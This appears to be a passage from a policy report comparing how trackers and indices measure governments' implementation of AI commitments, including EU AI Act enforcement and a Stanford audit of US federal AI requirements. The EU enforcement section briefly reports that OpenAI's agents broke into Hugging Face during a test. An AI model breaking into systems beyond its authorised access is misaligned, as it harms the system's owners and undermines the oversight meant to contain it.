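These choices affect some countries more than others. State laws can raise the United States' result in the World Internet Conference's assessment but not in the Global Index. Ethiopia's data-protection law lets people contest decisions made entirely by computer, and Adams and colleagues praise it as a binding protection, but it would count in the World Internet Conference's assessment only if it mentions AI. A more serious problem for tracking states is that a government can get credit for safety tests and transparency reports that its companies produced on their own.

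### When nobody finds any evidence

When a search finds no evidence, both indices score the country much as if its government had done nothing. The Global Index gives the country no points, and the other assessment records a "No". The World Internet Conference warns that finding no evidence does not prove that an arrangement is missing, but the warning does not change the tier.

In the Global Index, a government that published nothing about its implementation could lose up to 16 points from its total, a large loss when the average is 35. In June 2026, the American government ordered a classified process for testing advanced models. That process would earn no points in either index unless officials published something about it.

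The 55% figure could therefore be too low, if governments acted without publishing anything, or too high, if implementation ought to mean more than a workshop. Adams and colleagues reply to the first problem that the index measures what the public can verify, not everything governments do. This is a reasonable standard for holding governments to account, since citizens cannot rely on an oversight body that nobody can find. It is less reasonable when people quote the 55% as the share of policies that governments have put into practice.

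Errors can also spread from one tracker to another. The World Internet Conference lists the OECD's policy database among its sources for national strategies, ethical standards and coordinating bodies. Aaronson found that governments' contact points leave things out of that database. The coders are supposed to base their judgments on original documents, which should catch false entries, but omissions are harder to notice.

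The Global Index treats missing statistics differently from missing evidence of government action. If a country has no current figure for the rule of law or consumer protection, for example, the index uses one from an earlier year if available. Otherwise, it usually uses the average for countries in the same region and income group. Seven of Kosovo's 15 statistics on general conditions were missing and were estimated. Kosovo scored 0 on AI policy, but its general conditions raised its total to 18.6, just above that of Tajikistan, which scored 10.6 on policy.

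Palestine lacked eight of the 15 statistics, and its rank moved by at least ten places when the auditors left out the estimates for missing statistics. Adeleke and colleagues concede that its rank may partly reflect the estimation method. They still think it is better to estimate a missing statistic than to omit it, because omitting it amounts to assuming that the country would have scored the same on it as on the related ones.

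The AI Governance International Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, began with 14 countries in February 2024 and has since added more. It estimates missing data from a country's past results and from correlations between indicators. This is reasonable for figures that change slowly, such as the number of AI researchers, but it would be a poor way to measure implementation. A government that closed its monitoring programme without announcing it could keep its old score, and another could get credit for an oversight body it doesn't have because countries with similar laws usually have one.

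### Unable or unwilling

Even when the evidence is complete, a low score does not show why a government did so little. The government may lack money and skilled staff, or it may not want to act. The difference matters because training and funding can help a government that is unable to act, while public criticism is more useful against one that is unwilling.

The two forewords to the Global Index disagree about how to interpret low scores. Robert Opp, of the UN Development Programme, warns against reading low scores in developing countries simply as a lack of ambition. "Implementation gaps, in many contexts, are development gaps," he writes, pointing to shortages of money, infrastructure and technical skill, and to weak bargaining power.

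Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that poorer countries lack bargaining power, because they have to regulate foreign technology that they depend on and cannot yet replace. He rejects the usual explanation that they lack capacity and need help to catch up, pointing out that Peru has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South.

The scores give some support to the capacity explanation. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, the 13 high-income countries were clearly better prepared than the others. But the eight upper-middle-income countries scored about the same overall as the three poorer ones, so readiness does not rise steadily with income. Three countries are too few to say much about poorer countries in general.

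But capacity cannot be the whole explanation. New Zealand has far better general conditions than Nigeria but scores much lower on AI policy. Its government may have decided that existing laws are enough, in which case the low score reflects a choice rather than a lack of capacity.

Many governments seem to prefer policies that offer people something over policies that restrict employers or expose officials to criticism. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on retraining workers in 72 countries but frameworks on protecting workers from AI in only 39. Only 24 countries require the government to disclose the algorithms it uses, and even in Europe the share is 31%. Keeping a list of these algorithms takes some work, but surely less than retraining a workforce.

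Dhar thinks funders of AI governance work share the blame, because they have been quicker to pay for courses and conferences than for independent oversight. If he is right, a country may have many workshops and no regulator partly because of what donors were willing to support.

Budgets would help to distinguish governments that lack the capacity to oversee AI from those that choose not to. A government that funds an oversight body but cannot find qualified inspectors has a capacity problem, while one that spends heavily on promoting AI and nothing on overseeing it has made a choice. The Global Index records whether a strategy includes a budget, but its score does not depend on how much the government then spends.

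## Treaty ratifications and binding national law

Counting treaty ratifications takes almost no judgment, unlike compiling the country indices, which rest on thousands of small judgments about evidence. A government has either ratified a treaty or not, and an official record gives the date. The count is exact, but it shows very little about what governments do.

### One ratification in two years

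In late October 2026, the Dutch government's record of the Council of Europe convention on AI listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Besides the EU, the signatories are 15 Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

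Even after enough signatories ratify the convention, it takes effect only on the first day of the month after a three-month wait (Werner, 2024, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). If four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, it would start on 1 April 2027.

The same article also spreads a wrong count of ratifications. In an update dated August 2025, it reports that the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force that November. More than a year later, none of the four had ratified it, and France has not signed it separately. Anyone can catch this mistake by opening the treaty record, whereas most scores in this field are harder to check.

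A country-by-country table can be accurate and still mislead. None of the EU's 27 members has signed the convention in its own name, so the table would leave Germany and France blank, even though the EU has declared that the convention will apply throughout its members' territory in matters within the EU's powers. A tracker could reasonably count the EU as one party or as 27 countries, but it has to choose one method and state it.

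States also ratify treaties well before they put them into practice. The EU plans to apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, but some of the Act's main duties do not start until December 2027. If the convention took effect in April 2027, the EU would be bound by it for eight months before those duties applied. Other EU laws might cover part of the gap.

### Coding single rules instead of whole documents

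*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published by Josephine Schwab and colleagues in August 2026, breaks laws and policies into separate rules, whereas treaty counts treat a whole text as one unit. It covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The twenty jurisdictions are the EU and 19 others that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of the most advanced models, so the study leaves out the United States and China. It also leaves out the Council of Europe convention, because the convention covers AI in general and creates no duty specific to general-purpose models.

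The coders looked for rules in four areas:

- assessing risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society
- evaluating models, or checking what companies claim about them
- banning dangerous uses or abilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Each document was read in full, and each relevant section was normally recorded as one provision, along with who has the duty, how firmly the text states it and, where relevant, the consequences of ignoring it. This produced 382 provisions from 101 documents, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the 85 and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, including France and Germany, whose binding rules all come from the EU.

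| Jurisdiction | Documents | Provisions | Binding provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tracker that counted documents would rank India well above South Korea, although South Korea has eight times as many binding provisions. Nor would the count show what the rules cover. Britain's twelve binding rules all come from a law on online safety and a law on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

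Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. This is weaker evidence of broad agreement than it appears, because the sixteen include Chile, whose provisions all come from one bill that has been before its legislature since 2024.

Their best-known conclusion is that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. However, their detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. A safer conclusion is that at most two of the twenty jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, have such a duty. Such duties are rare either way, since only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding.

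Coding each provision separately also shows whether a rule has the parts it needs to work. A duty to report incidents needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions, 19 state no consequence. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU rules, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours. A tracker that recorded only whether a country's documents mention incident reporting would treat all 27 alike.

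### Recording that nothing is there

When coders find no rule, most databases leave the entry blank, so readers cannot tell whether anyone looked. Schwab and colleagues instead recorded a "confirmed absence" once they had finished a set search. A researcher had to check official gazettes, statute databases and the relevant ministries and regulators, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. An outside expert then reviewed the findings. If the researcher could not complete the search, the entry read "coverage uncertain".

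South Africa has no provision in any of the four areas. The only document that might have counted was a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026. In the OECD's database, a blank entry for South Africa could mean either that it had no policy or that its contact point had not reported one.

The total number of absences is less informative than the finding that ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own. The dataset contains 205 absences, 78 of them on incident reporting, even though twenty jurisdictions and four areas give only 80 combinations. The coders evidently recorded absences for individual documents too, so a country with many documents can have many absences.

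A confirmed absence can still be wrong, because the team had no fluent readers of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean and relied partly on AI translation for documents in those languages. The study also excludes defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules.

Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the 22% is not a global estimate. Their data end on 30 July 2026. They built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. They usually counted each section once, so a country that drafts shorter sections could get a higher count for the same duties.

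Most importantly for tracking, they did not check whether companies file the required reports or whether authorities read them. They recorded an authority's legal powers but not whether it has the staff to use them.

### The EU AI Act after adoption

The AI Act shows how much implementation remains after legislators pass a binding law. Its duties start on different dates, and in 2026 the EU moved some of those dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current dates in the table come from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

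| Part of the Act | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Member states name their authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, but most states were late |
| The Commission's power to enforce the rules on those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
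| Machine-readable marks on AI content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | New in 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The EU delayed the stand-alone high-risk rules by 16 months and the product rules by a year. Companies that do not yet follow them are not breaking the law, and neither is the EU, because its legislators may change their own deadlines. A tracker that records only the current deadlines would show everything on schedule, so it should record the original ones too.

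Member states have less of an excuse, because their deadline for naming authorities did not change. By March 2026, seven months after that deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for enforcement, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. Some of the other 19 may have chosen authorities without notifying the Commission, and a named contact point may not have any inspectors.

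Some governments were still late in appointing supervisors that summer. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an August article about the new rules on chatbots and deepfakes, reported that Denmark had yet to appoint a national supervisor. A country can name an authority for one part of the Act before another, so recording a single yes or no for each country would be too crude.

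*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that more than half of the national AI laws and bills since 2021 apply the EU AI Act. Schrepel concludes that enforcement now tests the EU's single market more than differences between national rules do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November, member states were comparing their experiences of market surveillance and banned practices at a meeting of the EU's AI Board.

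### What enforcement has occurred

The Commission itself enforces the Act for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose the largest risks got extra questions about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and dealt with the requests directly.

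In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The same month, campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

Four months is a short time, and asking for information is a normal first step. But the office is small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

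The Act also has gaps that better staffing would not close. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were taking part in a test, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting that this left enforcement unclear in this case. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

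A tracker should therefore record the model rules as "used in practice" for information requests only. It should give separate entries to evaluations, orders and fines, none of which appears to have occurred by late November.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has gone furthest of the other 19 jurisdictions in regulating general-purpose AI by binding law. Its framework act on AI and the implementing decree require companies to assess and manage the risks of the most powerful models. To fall under these rules, a model must have used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, be state of the art and pose a serious enough risk. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk from a tenth of that amount of training, though the company can argue otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would normally be subject to the EU's strictest duties but would not fall under South Korea's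 rules.

Neither the Korean act nor the decree sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which set no fixed deadline and no penalty. The government was consulting in mid-2026 on a further rule that might close part of the gap. A tracker that gave South Korea full marks for having a binding AI law would therefore miss a gap that anyone reading the law could find.

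Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is much lighter. It encourages AI research and use, calls for companies to cooperate and sets no fines. The mapping lists no binding Japanese provision on general-purpose AI, presumably because the act deals with AI in general. Japan would still rank level with South Korea in a count of national AI laws.

Japanese companies may nevertheless follow guidance closely. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Under a 2026 guideline, companies that sell generative AI to the government must pass checks before release and again after a major update. A company that refuses breaks no law but may lose the contract. The guideline does not apply to companies that never sell to the state, and one expert's account is not enough to establish how widely other companies follow guidance.

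### Does only binding law count?

There is a good case for counting only binding law, because governments can abandon a voluntary policy without asking a legislature, and companies can decline to take part. A Canadian expert interviewed for the mapping said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the main developers have not signed it. More than half of the 181 recommendations in the mapping rely only on the standing of whoever issued them.

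Some non-binding rules still have force because the issuer already has power over the recipient. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates published guidance on AI in 2026 that creates no new legal duty, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, according to one expert. These accounts come from a few specialists, and nobody has measured the effect.

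Later laws can also borrow wording from soft commitments. The Council of Europe convention defines an AI system in terms taken from the OECD. Even the AI Act relies on a voluntary text, because the most detailed safety rules for general-purpose models are in a code of practice that commits only the companies that sign it.

However, states' promises often don't become law. Brazil's general AI bill has been in its legislature for more than three years, and Chile's has little support from the government that took office in March 2026. Crediting either country with a law now would be a mistake, because its bill may never pass.

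Anton Leicht doubts that countries without a leading AI developer can do much to constrain foreign developers, even with binding laws. Leicht thinks these countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Schwab and colleagues, who set out to test Leicht's argument, reply that most of these countries already do.

Whether a provision is legally binding is worth recording, but it is a poor guide to who would notice a breach and what they could do about it. Of the 39 outright bans in the mapping, 27 name no means of detecting a breach. By contrast, 32 of the recommendations come from bodies that can enforce them, usually by requiring companies to comply or explain why not. Adding these to the binding provisions would raise the share with some legal or regulatory force from 22% to about 31%. That is still less than a third, so the case for binding law holds, but a tracker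 that ignored these recommendations would miss some of the rules most likely to change conduct.

### Laws that no summit caused

Many of the binding rules would probably exist even without the AI summits. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Britain's Online Safety Act became law days before the Bletchley Park summit. As with the EU and the Council of Europe convention, a law that predates a promise can put a government in compliance with it without counting as implementation.

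South Korea's legislature passed its AI law after the Seoul summit, but the timing alone does not prove that the summit influenced the law. A coder would have to check later drafts and the final law for anything missing from the drafts written before the summit, and look for references to the summit in official papers.

| What the coder finds | Compliance | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| The law came before the promise and does what it requires | Yes | None |
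| The government strengthened an older law because of the promise | Yes | Credit for the change only |
| The law came after the promise, and documents link the two | Yes | Yes |
| The law came after the promise, with no documented link | Yes | Unknown |

In each case, the coder should first check that the relevant duty already applies. A law that starts to apply in December 2027 can show that a government is preparing to keep its promise, but not that it is keeping it today.

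One law can also match several promises. The EU could cite the AI Act under the OECD Principles, the Council of Europe convention and various G7 and summit statements. Each citation might be fair, but a tracker that counted each one would make one law look like several actions. The tracker should give the law one entry and link it to every matching promise.

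## The audit of AI requirements inside the US government

Some AI laws assign tasks to the government itself, so outsiders can check whether officials carried out each one. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, did this for 45 legal requirements on US federal agencies and could confirm that agencies had met 12 of them, or 27%. The requirements come from American law, not from promises to other countries, but the audit is the closest available model for a strict test of international commitments.

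### The 45 requirements

The three Stanford researchers used one statute and two executive orders, which are binding instructions from the president to federal agencies. The AI Leadership Order of 2019 dealt mainly with research, data and regulation. The Trustworthy AI Order and the AI in Government Act, both from December 2020, dealt with agencies' own use of AI.

The researchers listed every action that these texts say an agency "shall" take, such as publishing a report or considering AI in its budget. For each one, they recorded the legal wording, the responsible body, the expected result and any deadline. They then searched public sources up to 23 November 2022 and gave each requirement one of three verdicts. They left out a 46th requirement because its deadline had not yet passed.

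| Source of the requirements | Total | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The abstract says the researchers could verify "fewer than 40 percent" of the requirements, which is true but makes the record sound better than it was. The phrase may come from the Leadership Order, where the figure was 39%. The main text gives the number implemented as 11, but the detailed tables add up to 12, which matches the 27% printed beside the 11.

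The statute had the worst implementation record. Agencies missed all four of its deadlines, including those for guidance on buying and using AI and for a new job category for AI specialists. The only requirement they met was to set up an AI centre at the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and buildings for other agencies. The evidence for this is an article from August 2020, four months before the statute became law. The centre already existed, so agencies appear to have met the requirement without having to act on it.

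### What a deadline changes

Regrouping the 45 requirements by whether they had a deadline gives a surprising result.

| Verdict | With a deadline | Without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 7 (27%) | 5 (26%) |
| Not known | 12 (46%) | 14 (74%) |
| Not implemented | 7 (27%) | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 19 |

The researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out almost the same share of requirements with and without deadlines. But every failure they recorded was on a requirement with a deadline, because an agency without a deadline could still act later.

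Lawrence and colleagues resolved doubtful cases in the agencies' favour because they assumed officials were at least making an effort. They accepted late work, such as a report on cloud computing that came out about 16 months after its deadline. They gave continuing duties full credit if public evidence strongly suggested that agencies were carrying them out.

Their rules for missing evidence overlap, however. Under one rule, a requirement with a deadline counts as not implemented if no public information confirms that the agency met it. Under another, a requirement counts as not known if there was no public reporting, often because the law did not demand any. The researchers probably used the first rule mainly where the agency had to publish something, but another team could classify the same cases differently.

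### From legal text to verdict

Section 6(c) of the Leadership Order shows how the audit worked. It required each agency with the power to regulate AI to write a plan for following new guidance from the White House budget office. Agencies had 180 days from the date of the guidance, which the budget office issued on 17 November 2020, so the plans were due on 17 May 2021. Agencies also had to post their plans online.

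The researchers then had to work out which agencies this covered. The leaders of a White House committee were supposed to decide, but the researchers found no published list and got no answer when they asked a committee member. They settled on 41 agencies: the main cabinet-level departments and offices, the independent regulators and the foreign aid agency.

They looked for each plan at the web address the budget office had specified, on Google, on the agency's own search page and in the government's AI library. Eighteen months after the deadline, they found five plans. The other 36 agencies had published none, so their verdict was "not implemented".

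That verdict does not reflect the plans that five agencies did publish. Counting the plans also does not show how good they were. The Department of Energy and the health department both count as having published a plan, but the Department of Energy answered "None" to every question, while the health department listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI, 32 collections of information and four planned regulatory actions.

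### Which agencies to count

The Trustworthy AI Order required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The share of agencies that failed to do so depended heavily on which agencies the researchers counted.

| Agencies counted | Without an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies and sub-agencies that the order might cover | 168 of 220 | 76% |
| Those with more than 400 staff | 78 of 125 | 62% |
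| Those with more than 400 staff and a known use of AI | 23 of 49 | 47% |

The last row is the fairest test, because the order did not make clear whether an agency with no AI had to publish anything. Even in that row, nearly half of the agencies had no inventory.

The published inventories were also incomplete. Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system that has its own public website. The housing department declared that it had no relevant uses, although an earlier study had found some.

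Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI first published the audit's findings in December 2022, in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. At least eight agencies then posted an inventory or an explanation. The timing does not prove that the audit prompted them, but if it did, checking on agencies improved compliance and took few resources.

### Unverified or undone

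The audit rated 26 of the 45 requirements "not known," so agencies may have met some or all of them. The true share of requirements met could be anywhere from 27%, if agencies met none of the 26, to 84%, if they met all of them, and public evidence cannot narrow that range.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asks officials directly, so its work could slightly reduce the uncertainty left by public searches. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered several of the requirements that the Stanford researchers had checked. Like them, GAO found that agencies had produced a plan for technical standards and set up the AI centre, but had not issued the guidance on buying and using AI or created the job category. Public searches therefore seem fairly reliable when they lead to a firm verdict.

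GAO also found out what had happened with two of the requirements whose status was unknown. The Trustworthy AI Order had told the government's personnel office to list the programmes that rotate staff between jobs, and to report on how these could bring in more AI experts. The office told GAO that it made the list after collecting data in June 2023, and that it was still finishing the report that December. Neither document existed when the Stanford researchers looked, although both deadlines had passed. Two cases are weak evidence about the other 24, but they are a reason not to assume that agencies had done the work without making it public.

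GAO examined 23 agencies, of which ten had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some and one was exempt. Only five of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses had given complete information about them. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, ten of which fully agreed with theirs. The White House science office rejected a recommendation to tell agencies which of them had to write AI plans. As of July 2024 GAO had received no update, so the question the Stanford researchers asked in 2022 apparently remained open.

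Neither audit shows that agencies handle AI worse than other subjects. Lawrence and colleagues concede that missed deadlines may be just as common in other policy areas, and they found few comparable studies. They give every requirement equal weight, but they publish their finding on each one so that others can weight them differently.

### Claims and confirmations under the 2023 order

In October 2023, President Biden issued a much longer executive order on AI. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* divides it into 150 requirements. The tracker's spreadsheet has separate columns for what the White House said about each requirement, what the responsible agency said and what outsiders could verify.

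| Tasks due within | Claimed as done by the White House | Confirmed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) |

These percentages are shares of the White House's claims, not of the whole order, so they cannot be compared with the 27% from the earlier audit. An overdue task that the White House never claimed to have finished would not lower them. They do show how far to trust an official list of achievements, since outsiders could not confirm about three in ten of the claims at 180 days.

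One disputed task required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. It was due on 28 January 2024. Two days before the deadline, the commerce secretary described the work as a survey of companies. The day after the deadline, the White House announced that the department had used its legal powers to compel the reports. Stanford HAI marked the task "in progress" because the department had not said which companies had to report and was required to keep collecting and evaluating reports.

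A later official audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined. This is consistent with the Stanford figures because GAO chose requirements that had clear deliverables and were due by the end of March 2024, and it could read agencies' documents and interview officials. It also accepted a framework that came out on 27 June, at least about three months late. Two of the 13 only required officials to "consider" something. The result is good evidence about those 13 tasks but weak evidence about the rest of the order.

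### When a president revokes the order

On 17 January 2025, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* reported that agencies had taken significant steps towards better leadership on AI. Three days later, President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The researchers closed their tracker, last updated in June 2024, so it does not show which completed tasks survived the revocation.

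A task that an agency completed and later undid counts as implemented if the question is whether officials did what they were told, but not if the question is whether the policy exists today. A tracker therefore needs a separate, dated entry for each question.

| Task | Did officials complete it? | Is the result still in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Report on using staff rotation to bring in AI experts | Yes, in February 2024 | Yes, as a finished document |
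| Public roadmap for guidance on AI | Yes, according to GAO in July 2024 | No, because the 2023 order itself served as the roadmap |
| Guidance requiring notice and an opt-out when agencies use AI | Yes, in 2024 | No, removed in April 2025 |
| Reports from companies on powerful models | In progress in mid-2024 | Unknown; the instruction has gone |

The Trustworthy AI Order required the roadmap in 2020, and the Stanford researchers marked it as not implemented. The budget office later argued that the 2023 order had superseded the task, and GAO accepted that order as fulfilling it. The roadmap has had no force since January 2025, but a tracker that stopped at GAO's decision would still list the requirement as fulfilled.

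The guidance was only partly reversed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) explains that the replacement guidance dropped the duties to notify people and let them opt out, but kept inventories, appeals and human oversight. Marking the whole document either "reversed" or "implemented" would therefore be wrong.

Counting work that was later undone can change a score considerably. If agencies completed 70 of 100 tasks and a new president undid 30 of those 70, agencies did 70% of the work but only 40% is still in place. Readers who saw only the first figure would miss the reversal, and they would blame officials who did their jobs if they saw only the second.

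Tasks that agencies had not finished by 20 January 2025 are more fairly labelled "withdrawn" than "not implemented", because the agencies were no longer required to finish them. But revoking an order does not cancel what the country promised abroad. If a revoked task was also the evidence that the United States was keeping a summit promise, the tracker should close its entry for the order and reopen the one for the promise. Some results also outlast the order, as the government's AI testing body did under new names.

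Agencies may be slower to carry out an order they expect to be reversed. President Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order after losing the 2020 election, and Lawrence and colleagues suggest that agencies may take such late orders less seriously. This could explain the order's low rate of confirmed implementation, but so could agencies' lack of expertise, staff and committed leaders, which is Lawrence and colleagues' main explanation.

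### What an audit like this needs

This kind of audit is possible when a text specifies who must act, by when and what they must produce. It also helps if they must publish the result, since many of the unknowns arose because nobody had to report. Even American law often did not meet these conditions. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that future requirements specify which agencies must comply, which kinds of AI they cover and what it means when an agency does not respond.

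International promises are usually much harder to audit, because they normally say "we" will act without specifying which government, let alone which ministry. The G7's workplan on AI and energy was an exception. An auditor who applied the Stanford method to a typical summit statement would probably mark most of it "not known".

Governments could fix much of this themselves, without renegotiating the statement, by publishing a list of tasks after each summit with a responsible ministry and a date for each. North Carolina's 2026 roadmap for AI already does this for every recommendation, according to Gaikwad and colleagues. They also found that the state's procedures for challenging and correcting AI decisions were still only advisory, so a later check would still be needed to see whether the listed tasks had been given legal force.

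## What the trackers share, and why their scores differ

The Toronto analysts put the G7's average compliance on AI at about 91%. Stanford researchers could confirm the completion of only 27% of the AI tasks that American law and executive orders had set for federal agencies. The Global Index on Responsible AI found some implementation in 55% of cases where a country had an active framework. All of these figures can be right, because each project scored different things, accepted different evidence and set a different standard for success.

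### The trackers side by side

| Tracker | Unit scored | Source of evidence | Scale | Time window | Independence from governments | What earns top marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and G20 Research Groups | One member on one promise | Public sources | −1, 0 or +1, shown as a percentage | About a year | High, though host ministries may influence which promises they score | Meeting the rule written for that promise |
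| OECD Policy Navigator | One policy | Government contact points and OECD analysts | None | Open-ended | Low | No marks |
| OECD.AI Index | One country | 28 indicators | Composite score | Updated yearly | Low | High values on the indicators, including national capacity |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | One company | The company's own answers | None | One report a year | Low; the OECD runs it | No marks |
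| Seoul Commitment Tracker | One company | Published safety policies | Letter grade | Up to February 2025 | High | A strong policy, in the staff's opinion |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | One country on each of 17 topics | Public sources, through local researchers | 0 to 100 | November 2023 to September 2025 | Fairly high; Canada and Britain helped fund it | A broad binding law plus three initiatives |
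| World Internet Conference | One country on each of 22 indicators | Public documents | D to S | Mostly up to August 2026 | Uncertain; it is based in Beijing and assesses China | Varies; for incidents, a law and a record of using it |
| Schwab and colleagues | One legal or policy provision | Laws and policy documents | Categories, such as binding or advisory | Up to 30 July 2026 | High | No marks |
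| Lawrence and colleagues | One legal requirement | Public searches | Implemented, not known or not implemented | Up to 23 November 2022 | High | Public proof that an agency did the task |
| Council of Europe treaty record | One state | Official notices | Signed or ratified | Continuous | Low, but easy to check | Ratification |

None of the ten trackers measures effectiveness. Nearly all depend on what governments or companies choose to publish, so official secrecy weakens all of those at once.

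The trackers differ, however, in how they treat missing evidence. Suppose ten governments make the same promise, and analysts find proof that six kept it but nothing about the other four. The Toronto rule gives each of those four −1, which produces a score of 60%. A tracker that leaves out unknowns would report 100%. Lawrence and colleagues would probably report six promises as implemented and four as not known, which is the most informative result but the hardest to summarize in a headline.

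The choice of unit matters just as much. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) doubted that anyone could measure how well states keep their agreements in general. They asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Counting borders would put Iraq's compliance at 60%, which is absurd because the two invasions mattered far more than the three borders it respected. An AI tracker makes a similar mistake if it gives a promise to hold a meeting the same weight as a promise to control dangerous models.

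The Toronto groups already have part of a remedy in the Global Governance Program's manual, which ranks domestic actions from a passing remark by an official, through money, staff and programmes, up to new laws and their enforcement. This ranking closely resembles the stages of implementation. But each promise has its own scoring rule, so a government can earn +1 for a low-level action. If the groups published the highest level each member had reached beside its score, readers could tell a country that hosted a seminar from one that passed a law.

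### One promise under four rules

Suppose Britain, the United States and Kenya had each promised to set up a public body that tests advanced AI. The actual statement, from Seoul, is looser, and Kenya did not sign it. Britain and the United States have such bodies. Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes, but CSIS listed no Kenyan institute in 2024. A coder would have to ask officials in Nairobi whether Kenya has set one up since, so its scores here are provisional.

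The four rules award points as follows:

- **Any relevant action:** 100 points if the government has done anything that fits the promise.
- **Existence:** 100 points if the body exists.
- **Funding and published tests:** 50 points for a budget, 25 for publishing a test of an American model in 2026, and 25 for publishing a test of a Chinese one.
- **Implementation stage:** 20 points for each of the five stages reached by December 2026.

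| Rule | United Kingdom | United States | Kenya | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any relevant action | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Existence | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| Funding and published tests | 100 | 75 | 0 | 58 |
| Implementation stage | 80 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Kenya's score for the same actions ranges from full marks to zero, depending on the scoring rule. Joining the network earns full marks under the loosest rule and 20 points under the stage rule, which counts it as restating the promise.

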